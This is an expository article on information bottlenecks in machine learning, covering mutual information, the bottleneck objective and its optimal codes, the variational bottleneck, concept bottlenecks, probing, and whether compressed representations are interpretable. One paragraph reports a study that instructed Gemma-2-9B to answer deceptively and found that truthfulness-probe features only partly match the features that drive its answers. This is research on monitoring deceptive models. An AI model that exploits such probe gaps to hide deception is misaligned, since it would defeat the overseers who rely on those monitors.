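# Information bottlenecks and explanation: what compressed representations keep, and whether people can recognise it

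## What a bottleneck is and what it is expected to explain

In machine learning, a bottleneck is a restriction on what information can pass from a model's input to its prediction. It may be a layer with very few units, added random noise, a rule that lets only part of the input through, or a layer that must hold the values of named properties, such as "striped" or "round". Engineers use bottlenecks to compress data and to make models more robust. Interpretability researchers, who study what models learn and why they behave as they do, also hope that if only a little information can get through, it will be what matters for the prediction, and that a person will be able to look at it and understand it.

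### A classifier with a narrow middle

Suppose a camera on the savannah takes greyscale photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, and a neural network has to decide whether each one contains a lion. The input, X, is the photograph, a list of 4,096 brightness values. The target, Y, is the correct answer, lion or no lion. The network computes many intermediate numbers, but at one point there are only eight, and these are the representation, T. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the photograph into these eight numbers, and the predictor is the part that turns them into a probability of "lion". Training adjusts both parts together until the probabilities fit a large set of photographs that people have labelled. The predictor receives only the eight numbers, so anything they omit about the photograph cannot affect the prediction.

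Nobody specifies what the encoder's eight numbers should stand for. They may carry any number of features. A feature here is a property of the input that a representation may carry, whether or not people have a word for it. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, note that researchers also use "feature" for things inside the network, such as a direction that an analysis tool returns or a component on which later computation depends. A human concept is a narrower kind of property, one that people name and can check in an example, like "has a mane". A network's features need not be human concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, allow that networks may use stable, reusable pieces of information that people lack the vocabulary to describe, and they observe that most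 interpretability research has concentrated on the kind people readily understand.

### Counting in bits

How much a channel lets through is a question for information theory, whose basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

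I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result, but gets one call in ten wrong. A listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the call and 0.47 bits after it, so the call carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

If the listener now repeats the call to a third person, with the same rate of error, the message that arrives is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Repetition cannot win back what the first call lost, and neither can any cleverer treatment of it. This is the data processing inequality. In a model that computes T from X alone, it reads

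I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

No layer of a network can hold more information about the target than the input does. A layer that keeps all of that information is called a sufficient representation.

A compressed representation can usually discard a great deal. If each pixel of the savannah photograph takes one of 256 values, the file can hold up to 32,768 bits. But the answer to a question with two possible answers contains at most one bit, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, using their own example of a lion.

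Two coins are enough to show what happens to the rest. Let the input be a penny and a dime, both fair, and let the target be the penny. The input holds 2 bits, of which 1 concerns the target. The dime is a nuisance, which Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define as a variable that affects the input but shares no information with the target. A representation that copies both coins is sufficient and carries 1 bit of nuisance. One that copies only the penny is also sufficient and carries none. Achille and Soatto prove the general rule. If T is sufficient, then for any nuisance N that can reach T only through the input,

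I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

Reducing I(X;T) while T stays sufficient lowers the amount of nuisance information T can hold, which reaches zero when I(X;T) = I(X;Y). This is about the best formal support for the idea behind bottlenecks, but it holds only if T is sufficient. A representation that copies only the dime also carries just 1 bit, but it is useless for predicting the penny.

What counts as a nuisance depends on the target. The hour changes nearly every pixel, but if lions visit the camera as often by night as by day, it gives no information about whether a lion is present. For a network that had to tell the time, the light would be the signal and the lion a nuisance.

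### Four ways to restrict a channel

The simplest restriction is to limit the number of units, as in the layer of eight numbers. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, cite principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises data in a few weighted sums, as an example of limiting the number of dimensions. Sparsity, a related restriction, keeps many units but lets only a few be active at once. Limiting the number of units controls information only roughly, because it does not limit how finely each number can vary. Achille and Soatto also stress that a representation can carry the least possible information and still have many dimensions.

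Adding noise to a representation obscures its fine distinctions. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, tested this on a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention heads to pass information between them. Murphy put a noisy channel behind each of the 36 heads and penalised every bit the heads sent during training. With no attention, the network classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. Letting through at most about 0.14 bits per patch already raised accuracy by one or two percentage points.

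In selection, a part of the model called the selector chooses pieces of the input, such as a few words of a review or a few patches of a photograph, and the predictor receives only those pieces.

Concept supervision targets the meaning of a layer by training it to predict a list of human concepts ("has a mane", "has a tufted tail"). The model then makes its final prediction from that layer. Models of this kind are called concept bottleneck models. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) question whether the concept layer narrows anything, since a unit that can predict a concept may also encode other information.

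### The transcript and the sound wave

The phrase "information bottleneck" comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which uses speech as a motivating example. A recording of someone talking contains the words, the pitch of the voice, the accent, and the echo of the room. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy but keeps all the words and their meaning.

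Information theory in its original form had no way to specify which parts of a signal matter, such as the words in a recording rather than the echo. Tishby and colleagues add a second variable, the target, and call information relevant to the extent that it is about the target. For speech recognition, the target is the transcript. For speaker identification, it is the speaker's name, so a good summary must keep the pitch and accent. Tishby and colleagues then treat finding a summary as a trade-off between its size and the information it holds about the target, as if squeezing the signal through the neck of a bottle.

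The transcript is a persuasive example because it is far smaller than the recording, preserves what the task needs, and makes sense to anyone who can read. Expecting the same of bottlenecks in general means making three separate claims: that the channel discards information, that what remains is relevant to the target, and that people can recognise what remains.

A recording cut off after its first second satisfies only the claim about discarding, because it is small but has lost most of the words. A representation can also keep what is relevant without being recognisable. Running the transcript through a file-compression program makes it shorter still and keeps every word recoverable, but nobody can read the result. The transcript was legible because people had already invented writing, not because it was short. Mutual information does not capture this difference. Achille and Soatto remark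 that any one-to-one recoding of a representation preserves its sufficiency, its minimality and its insensitivity to nuisances, so a measurement in bits gives a page and its cipher the same score. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same image as a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the photograph, but a person on the savannah could recognise the lion in time only from the picture.

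Researchers nonetheless often infer that compressed representations will be easier to understand. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes compressing a concept layer, arguing that concise concepts are easier for a person to interpret. Murphy concludes that restricting information during training makes models intrinsically more interpretable, but the measurements cover only how much each attention head sends and to which patches. They help a specialist trace the network but don't by themselves show what the messages mean. Mack and colleagues hypothesise that almost any large set of nearly perpendicular directions, used as a sparse bottleneck, will induce interpretable features, and they treat this as a claim to test. That seems the right attitude to all of these proposals, because the inequalities above don't imply any of them.

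### What an explanation would have to do

A bottleneck explains a prediction only if a person can tell what information the representation carries and the prediction depends on that information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. An interpretation can have either without the other. For example, a component that learns from reasons people wrote can be used to write out reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided. *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on building concept layers automatically, extends the warning to concept bottlenecks in general, since people can trust an explanation in familiar terms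 whether or not it is accurate. Convincing people also doesn't show that they can tell what a bottleneck carries, since a person may be quite sure that one of the eight numbers means "mane" and be wrong.

A bottleneck guarantees by construction that the prediction depends on T as a whole, because the predictor has no other input, but not that it depends on every feature someone finds in T. The eight numbers might encode both the mane and the height of the grass, while the predictor uses only the height of the grass.

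Researchers usually look for features with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from a representation. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term, trained probes at different layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. By the data processing inequality, the later layers held no more information about the answer than the pixels did, so the error fell because the information was in a form the probes could use more easily. Probes can also improve when the network has learned nothing. On images of handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

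A successful probe therefore shows that a property is present in a form the probe can use, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this among the method's main limitations. Showing that the model uses the property requires a test that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires such a test of any explanation, and points to earlier methods that gave the same output after researchers had randomised the model's weights. The natural test is to alter the feature and see whether the prediction changes.

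Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Google's language model, to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a probe that predicts from one of the model's layers whether a statement is true. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the layer's values down into 16,384 features. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed the answer on 13% of statements for a set of 16 features and on 27% for a set of 54. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and deleting random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features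 on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the shared features changed 12% of answers, the probe-only features 8.5%, and random features still 1%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answer. A model can depend on a feature to a greater or lesser degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg say of faithfulness, and a probe's score does not measure that degree.

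## How the information bottleneck chooses what to keep

Tishby and colleagues expressed the trade-off between a summary's size and its relevance as an optimisation problem and derived the form any solution must take. Their result lets us check on paper which differences between inputs an ideal compressor keeps and which it erases.

A code, in this setting, is a rule that assigns each input x to a code word t. The rule can be random, and p(t|x) is the probability that x goes to t. The representation T is the code word that comes out. The best code minimises

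I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

Each bit that T carries about the input adds 1 to this total, and each bit about the target subtracts β. T can never hold more information about the target than about the input, so when β is 1 or less, no code can bring the total below zero, and sending every input to the same code word is optimal. As β rises above 1, keeping finer distinctions between inputs can lower the total. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) restate the problem as finding the code with the smallest I(X;T) among those that reach a set minimum for I(T;Y). They note that Witsenhausen and Wyner had posed the same problem in 1975 for a different purpose.

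### The formula for the best code

The best code satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x)

Here p(y|x) stands for the probabilities of the target's possible values given one particular input. The term p(y|t) averages those probabilities over all the inputs that share the code word t, which makes it the best forecast open to a predictor that receives only t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much worse this forecast is than one based on the input itself:

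KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two forecasts agree and grows as they move apart. The exponential turns a large divergence into a small probability, and a larger β makes the drop steeper. The factor p(t), the overall frequency of the code word, makes common code words more likely still, which keeps I(X;T) low. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

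Earlier theory of lossy compression required someone to decide in advance how bad each kind of error is. For photographs, an engineer might choose the squared difference in brightness, and that choice determines which features count. In the information bottleneck, the KL divergence measures how bad an error is by how much it worsens the prediction of the target. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure from the objective instead of assuming it.

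The input x enters the right-hand side only through p(y|x), so two inputs with the same p(y|x) have the same chance of going to each code word at every value of β, however different they look. Suppose the target is whether a mushroom is edible. A yellow chanterelle and a white field mushroom are interchangeable in the code because both are certainly edible. A field mushroom and a young destroying angel look much alike, but they are not interchangeable because the destroying angel is deadly.

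The formula doesn't give the code directly, because p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the code. Tishby and colleagues instead start from any code and improve it repeatedly. They work out how often the code uses each code word, which gives p(t), and average p(y|x) over the inputs behind each code word, which gives p(y|t). They then put both into the formula to get a new p(t|x), and repeat. No step can raise the quantity being minimised, which cannot fall below zero, so the process converges. It can converge on a code that is only locally best, so different starting points may lead to different answers.

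### Shape and colour

Suppose an input X is equally likely to be a round red object, a round blue one, a square red one or a square blue one. The target Y equals 1 for 90% of round objects and 10% of square ones, whatever their colour. Identifying X takes 2 bits. Knowing the shape reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits.

Suppose β is 2 and there are two code words, A and B. An arbitrary starting code might send the round red object to A 80% of the time, the round blue one 60%, the square red one 50% and the square blue one 30%. Under this code, Y equals 1 for 61% of the objects in A and 37% of those in B. Putting these figures into the formula gives a new code that sends both round objects to A 73% of the time and both square ones 36% of the time. After this single step, the code no longer depends on colour, because p(y|x)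 is the same for red and blue. Further steps separate the shapes more sharply, until round objects go to A about 95% of the time and square ones about 5%.

The table compares this code with some alternatives.

| What the code keeps | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | Total at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shape, wrong 5.4% of the time | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
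| Shape | 1 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Shape and colour | 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

Keeping only the shape halves the size of the description and loses nothing about Y. At β = 2, however, a code that by design records the wrong shape about one time in twenty does even better, because removing those errors would lengthen the description by more than the extra information about Y justifies. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the exact solution for symmetric two-valued problems like this one. The best code is always the true value, flipped with some fixed probability. The flips become rarer as β rises, and at β = 5 they affect about one object in 6,500.

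As β falls the flips become more common, and at β = 1.56 the code word is a coin toss. Below that the best code keeps nothing, although shape is a strong predictor of Y. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, derive a formula that explains the number. For any group of inputs S, they define

β₀(S) = (1/p(S) − 1) / E[p(y|S)/p(y) − 1]

where the average E runs over the target values of the group's members. If β exceeds this figure for at least one group, the best code keeps something. For the round objects, p(S) is one half, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64, and 1/0.64 is 1.5625. In general the formula guarantees only that learning happens above the threshold, but here the threshold is exact.

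The features that are easiest to keep, those with the lowest β thresholds, belong to groups that are large, predict the target with high confidence, and have an outcome that is uncommon elsewhere. The round red object alone predicts Y just as well as the round pair, but it is half as common, and its threshold is 4.69. For the red objects the denominator is zero, so no value of β is large enough.

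Wu and colleagues saw the same threshold in networks trained with an approximate version of the bottleneck objective. The networks learned to classify images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, 20% of which had deliberately been given the wrong label. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rose sharply. The formula gives a threshold of 2.78 if the two digits are equally common and perfectly distinguishable. Part of the gap may come from the networks' limited capacity, which Wu and colleagues note makes a model behave as though the labels were more uncertain than they are. With noisier labels the threshold could reach about 500. Setting β too low can therefore remove even the most relevant feature in the data.

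### What happens to colour

Colour is a nuisance here, because it is independent of Y. Achille and Soatto's limit on what a sufficient T can hold about a nuisance N follows from a short chain of steps:

I(X;T) ≥ I(Y,N;T) = I(N;T) + I(Y;T|N) ≥ I(N;T) + I(Y;T)

The first step holds because Y and N affect T only through the input. The last step holds because N and Y are independent, so information about one cannot also be information about the other. If T is sufficient, I(Y;T) equals I(X;Y), so T can contain at most I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits about N.

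For the code that keeps only shape, the bound allows at most 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits about colour, but the code carries none. For the code that copies the whole input, the bound is 1.469 bits and the true figure is 1. In both cases the bound is too high by 0.469 bits, which equals H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains when the input is known. Achille and Soatto show that the gap can be no larger than this: for any sufficient code, there is some nuisance about which the code's information comes within H(Y|X) of the bound. If the input fixed the target completely, the bound would be exact.

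Many misleading features are not nuisances in this sense, because they do correlate with the target. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) cites an image classifier that learned to tell camels from cows by the colour of the background. If people label the animals by shape, the background is redundant, because it predicts the label but adds nothing once the shape is known. The formula for the best code ignores redundant features too. If most of the round objects were red, colour would predict Y, but p(y|x) would still depend only on shape, so the code would still treat a red square and a blue square alike. This result relies on knowing the true probabilities. If every camel in a set of photographs stands on sand, the photographs don't show whether the label depends on the animal's shape or the background.

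### Strongest features first

The shape example has only one feature worth keeping, but *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solves a case with many. The input and the target are lists of numbers that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. This case is a clear example of how a bottleneck lets the most important features through first.

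Suppose the input consists of three independent measurements, each correlated with a different part of the target, and the correlations ρ are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best code multiplies each measurement by a gain and adds noise of a fixed size. A measurement with zero gain is lost, because only the noise remains. Chechik and colleagues prove that the gain stays at zero until β exceeds 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the measurement's variance that remains once the target is known. For independent pairs λ is 1 − ρ², so the code starts to keep a measurement when β exceeds 1/ρ².

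| Correlation with target | Bits available about the target | Enters at β | Bits kept at β = 5 | Bits about the target at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 2.78 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 |

As β rises, the code starts to include the measurements one after another. Each measurement has a gain of zero at its own threshold, and the gain grows from there, so the total information rises smoothly while the number of features rises in jumps. At β = 5, the code transmits the strongest measurement with a gain of 4.0, the middle one with a gain of 1.1, and the weakest not at all. Each additional bit also provides less information about the target than the one before. Just above a threshold, a bit about that measurement provides ρ² bits about the target, and this amount falls as the description becomes more precise.

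Relevance here means correlation with the target. The compressed representation never includes a measurement unrelated to the target, even if it varies enormously, but it includes one that varies little early on if it predicts the target well. The order in which features enter depends only on the data, but β has no natural scale. In one example that Chechik and colleagues plot, the strongest feature has a λ of 0.95, so the representation keeps nothing until β reaches 20.

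In real data the measurements are rarely independent. The code then transmits weighted sums of them. Under the theorem, these are the same sums found by canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s that finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. Analysts who use the older technique run a significance test to decide how many combinations to keep, whereas in the bottleneck β sets both the number and the gains. A sum such as "0.7 times height minus 0.4 times age plus 0.2 times pulse" may well be the most relevant feature in a medical data set even if doctors have no word for what it measures. The three measurements above were recognisable only because the example started with features that were already separate.

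### A version for neural networks

The alternating algorithm needs a table with the probability of every input and of every target value given that input. Nobody can write such a table for photographs. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the exact objective with an approximation that a neural network can minimise by ordinary training.

For each input, the encoder used by Alemi and colleagues computes a mean and a spread for every unit of the bottleneck, and T is drawn at random from the resulting Gaussian distribution. A wide spread hides fine distinctions because the distributions for similar inputs overlap. To make the encoder trainable despite the random draw, Alemi and colleagues first draw a standard noise value, then scale it by the spread and add the mean. For any given noise value, T is then an ordinary function of the mean and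 spread, so the adjustments to them can be calculated during training.

The predictor turns T into probabilities q(y|t) for the target. Training minimises the average over the data of

KL[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] − β log q(y|t)

The first term penalises each input's cloud for differing from a fixed reference distribution r(t), usually a standard Gaussian. If every cloud matched the reference, T would have the same distribution for every input and carry no information about the input. The second term is the usual prediction loss, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Lowering this loss raises a guaranteed minimum for I(T;Y).

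The penalty stands in for I(X;T), which is the average divergence of each cloud from p(t), the mixture of all the clouds. Computing that mixture would require running the encoder on every possible input, so Alemi and colleagues substitute r(t). The cost of the substitution is easy to state:

average KL[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] = I(X;T) + KL[p(t) ‖ r(t)]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the penalty is at least as large as I(X;T). A penalty of 10 bits therefore means that T carries at most 10 bits about the input. This bound holds for the distribution of inputs over which the penalty is averaged.

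Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 256 units in the bottleneck. The network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. They put the weight on the penalty rather than the prediction loss, so a weight of 0.001 in their notation is a β of 1,000 here. The best results came with β between about 100 and 1,000, where the penalty was somewhere between 10 and 100 bits. At lower values of β, the error rose sharply because the bottleneck no longer carried the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

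The most accurate networks could thus have kept several times more information than the answer requires. If the penalty is 10 bits and T is sufficient, Achille and Soatto's bound allows up to 6.7 bits about slant, stroke width and anything else that varies between images of the same digit. The networks may have kept less than that, since the penalty overstates I(X;T), but their accuracy doesn't show that they kept only the digit.

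When Alemi and colleagues used a bottleneck with two units, they could plot each test image's cloud as an ellipse on a plane. Lowering β made the ellipses larger. At β = 10 the network still classified well, but ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped so much that it would have been hard to tell from T which image had produced it. With stronger compression, ellipses for different digits also overlapped, and eventually the encoding collapsed.

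Kudo finds that label smoothing, a common training technique, is close to this method. It replaces a label such as "certainly a seven" with one that leaves a little probability for every other digit. Kudo treats the model's output as T and proves that label smoothing can reach the best codes at any useful level of compression if the model is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels. The shape example breaks the second condition because round objects sometimes have Y = 0. In Kudo's experiments with conflicting labels, smoothing was not always optimal.

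### Finding the switches of a gene

A study of bacterial DNA comes close to what people hope for from a bottleneck. Bacteria regulate a gene largely through its promoter, a stretch of about 150 DNA letters where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds before copying the gene. Proteins called transcription factors bind to sites of roughly 20 letters in the same region and either help the enzyme or block it. Biologists have no reference table for locating these sites. In *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026) searched for them in the bacterium *E. coli* by compressing the promoter.

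Gökmen and colleagues used data from experiments that make thousands of copies of a promoter, change about a tenth of the letters in each, and measure how active the gene becomes. X is the list of changed positions and Y is the gene's activity. T consists of a few units that are either on or off. Each unit has a filter, a set of weights over the 150 positions, and switches on when the weighted sum of the changes passes a threshold. They adjusted the filters to maximise I(T;Y), then added units until I(T;Y) stopped rising. They did not penalise I(X;T). Instead, the number of units limits how much information T can carry, since n on-off units can carry at most n bits.

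The first tests used simulated promoters, where the right answer was known. When only RNA polymerase had a binding site, one filter found it and a second added nothing. When a blocking protein also had a site, a single filter covered both, with weights of opposite sign, because damage to one site lowers the gene's activity and damage to the other raises it. Two filters separated the sites. With two blocking proteins, the information levelled off at three filters, one per site. A single filter therefore combined two sites rather than keeping only the most important one.

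The main test on real data was araBAD, a set of genes for digesting the sugar arabinose that biologists have studied since the 1960s. Measuring the information at each position separately gives at least five peaks but doesn't show which belong together. With arabinose present, the compressed information levelled off at three filters, which lined up with the two known binding sites of the protein AraC and the binding site of RNA polymerase. Without arabinose, when AraC does not activate the genes, the information stayed low regardless of the number of filters.

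Gökmen and colleagues also ran the method on the promoter of another gene, tisB, in 39 growth conditions and found one to three sites in each. A site for a blocking protein appeared in most conditions but disappeared when the bacteria were exposed to hydrogen peroxide. This fits what biologists already knew, that the protein LexA normally keeps tisB switched off and that DNA damage lifts this block.

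The features that a narrow channel kept in these experiments were mostly things that specialists could name and had found by other means. This is due in large part to the subject matter. A promoter influences its gene almost entirely through how strongly a handful of proteins bind to it, so the letters that carry information lie together in a few compact sites. The researchers' own knowledge also helped. In the simulations the filters found the sites on their own, but laboratory measurements are noisy, so for those Gökmen and colleagues confined each filter to a window and biased its width towards 15 to 25 letters, the usual size of a site. They also chose to stop adding filters at the plateau; many more would have begun to pick out single letters.

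The filters group DNA by what it does, which is not always how biologists would divide it. In a simulated promoter where two distant sites work only together, by bending the DNA into a loop, one filter covered both. In the real promoter of ybiY, a gene whose regulation nobody had mapped, one filter fell past the recorded start of copying, inside the gene itself. Gökmen and colleagues suggest that the recorded start may be wrong or that the gene has a regulatory site in an unexpected place, and they propose mutating that region in living bacteria to find out.

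## Why an optimal compression can leave out the reasons

In the shape and colour example, the best code kept the shape, which a person would also give as the reason for predicting Y. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because it measures only how much information T holds about the input and the target. Often, T can hold information about an answer in the fewest bits by storing the answer itself.

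### A copy of the label

Suppose every photograph has exactly one correct label, so that Y is a function of X. Most collections of labelled images are like this, if only because each image appears once, with one label, and the data therefore contain no disagreements. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, prove that a copy of the label, T = Y, is then an optimal code for every β above 1. The proof needs only two facts: a code cannot hold more bits about the label than about the input, and it cannot hold more than H(Y) bits about the label. So for β above 1,

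I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y)

For the copy, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) both equal H(Y), so its total equals the lower limit on the right, and no code can have a lower total.

Any other code that reaches the limit must also hold the whole label and nothing else about the input. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the best code uses all of them to name the class. Suppose the classes are animals, and a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, hooves and upright mane. The code word for "zebra" implies stripes, because all zebras have them. But the code word is the same whether the stripes were in plain view or tall grass hid them and the classifier relied on the mane. The encoder identifies the class before the bottleneck, and the predictor only reads it from the code.

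Raising β does not bring the intermediate steps back. With deterministic labels, copying the whole input gives a total that is H(X) − H(Y) bits higher than copying the label at every finite β, although *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) describes T = X as an optimal code in the limit of very large β, where compression stops.

When β is exactly 1, many codes tie for the optimum, including mixtures that output the label with probability α and a blank otherwise. For ten balanced classes, the mixture with α = ½ holds 1.66 bits about the input. All of them are about the label, so no code of that size can hold more information about it. In general, a code that holds R bits about the input can hold at most the smaller of R and H(Y) about a deterministic label, and the mixtures reach this limit for every R up to H(Y). Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck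 and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, list deterministic labels among the few cases with an exact solution. They prove that computing the optimum for arbitrary X and Y is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. With deterministic labels, anyone who has the labelling rule can write down an optimal code without a search.

Kolchinsky and colleagues contrast this with what people expect from compression. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, including border collies, golden retrievers, coffeepots and teapots. A person who had to use fewer classes would merge the two dogs before merging a dog with a teapot. If the classes are equally common, a code that merges them into 500 sensible pairs holds 8.97 bits about the label instead of 9.97. A code that pairs them at random and a code that gives the exact class about 90% of the time and a blank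 otherwise also hold 8.97 bits, and all three are optimal for their size.

The ordinary objective can't even find most of these codes. Each bit about the input provides exactly one bit about the label until the label is complete, so at a fixed price per bit it pays to keep either all of them or none. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore propose squaring the compression term:

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y)

Each additional bit now adds a larger penalty than the last. The best code keeps β/2 bits, or H(Y) if that is smaller. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) extends the idea to a family of convex penalties. For deterministic labels, it gives the exact relation between the multiplier and the size of the code, so an engineer can aim for a chosen size in a single training run.

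Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on the MNIST digits, using a noisy bottleneck with two units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of result. With no compression penalty, T held about 11.5 bits about the image. With a moderate penalty, each digit had its own tight cluster, and with a strong one, all the digits shared a single cluster. The squared objective also found codes in between, with six or three clusters. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to single out two digits and group the rest together, and if the digits are equally common, all 45 hold 0.92 bits. The squared objective therefore recovers the full range of trade-offs, but it does not select for meaningful groups.

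Labels are rarely perfect, and the result survives a little noise. Suppose a small share of labels depart from the rule, let ε be twice that share, and let k be the number of classes. Kolchinsky and colleagues define

γ = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂ k

and prove that the best code's size, I(X;T), lies between H(Y) − γβ/(β − 1) and H(Y) + γβ. With ten balanced classes, one exceptional label in a thousand and β = 2, the size stays within about 0.17 bits of 3.32. With one exception in a hundred, the margin is already 1.3 bits, so the theorem says little about data on which people often disagree. In such cases the best code can also record degrees of confidence, such as "probably a zebra" and "almost certainly a zebra", because it still sorts inputs by p(y|x). It still has no need to record what the confidence rests on.

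All of this concerns the optimal compression, which an ordinary network may never approach. Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that if a network makes no errors on its training data, every layer must hold all H(Y) bits about those labels, so the layers can differ only in how much other information they hold. The stripes and the mane are therefore more likely to be found in the layers before an optimal bottleneck than in the bottleneck itself.

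### Every cipher scores the same

A richer target would force the code to keep more information. Suppose the target is a list of four yes-or-no properties of an animal (stripes, hooves, mane, horns) and all 16 combinations occur. A four-bit code can keep all four properties, but there are about 21 trillion ways to match the 16 combinations to the 16 code words. Only 384 of them make each bit stand for a single property or its opposite. In the rest, at least one bit depends on more than one property.

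The objective gives all 21 trillion versions the same score because each can be converted into any other and back without losing information. It would score a page of text and its encrypted copy equally for the same reason.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give an example of two neural networks that each turn an input into a single number, which determines which of two classes the input belongs to. In the first network, one class lies below 0.5 and the other above it. In the second, both classes appear on both sides of 0.5 in equal proportion. The information bottleneck objective gives both networks the same score. But a simple rule that checks if the number exceeds 0.5 gets the full bit of information about the class from the first network and none from the second.

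Amjad and Geiger give another example, in which they count two networks as equivalent under the objective although the networks classify on different grounds. Each input has two coordinates. In one class, the first coordinate ranges from 0 to ½ and the second is close to 0. In the other class, the first is close to 0 and the second ranges from ½ to 1. One network adds the coordinates, while the other uses only the second coordinate. The network that uses only the second coordinate is more robust to disturbances, because it leaves a gap of nearly ½ between the classes, whereas adding the coordinates leaves almost none.

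Some researchers try to make representations more orderly by also requiring the units to be statistically independent. This would rule out many scrambled codes, but it could also rule out readable ones. Amjad and Geiger point out that the features people understand are often dependent. For example, an object's size and weight are both easy to understand, and large objects tend to be heavy.

### When the penalty is infinite

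The compression term has a more basic problem in ordinary networks, which add no noise. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and a single unit outputs an exact copy, T. The first ten binary digits of T hold 10 bits about X, the first hundred hold 100, and the digits never end, so I(X;T) is infinite. It stays infinite if the output is divided by a thousand, because multiplying by a thousand restores the original value.

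Amjad and Geiger prove that this is the normal situation. If the inputs vary continuously and the units use any of several common response curves, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, so training cannot minimise it. I(X;T) can be finite with other response curves, or when the inputs take only a finite number of values, but then it changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing a code word. Between those changes it is flat, so it gives training no direction to follow. For a data set of 60,000 distinct images, any network that gives each image its own code word has an I(X;T) of 15.9 bits, however it arranges the code words. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call the quantity vacuous in such networks because it doesn't depend on their weights.

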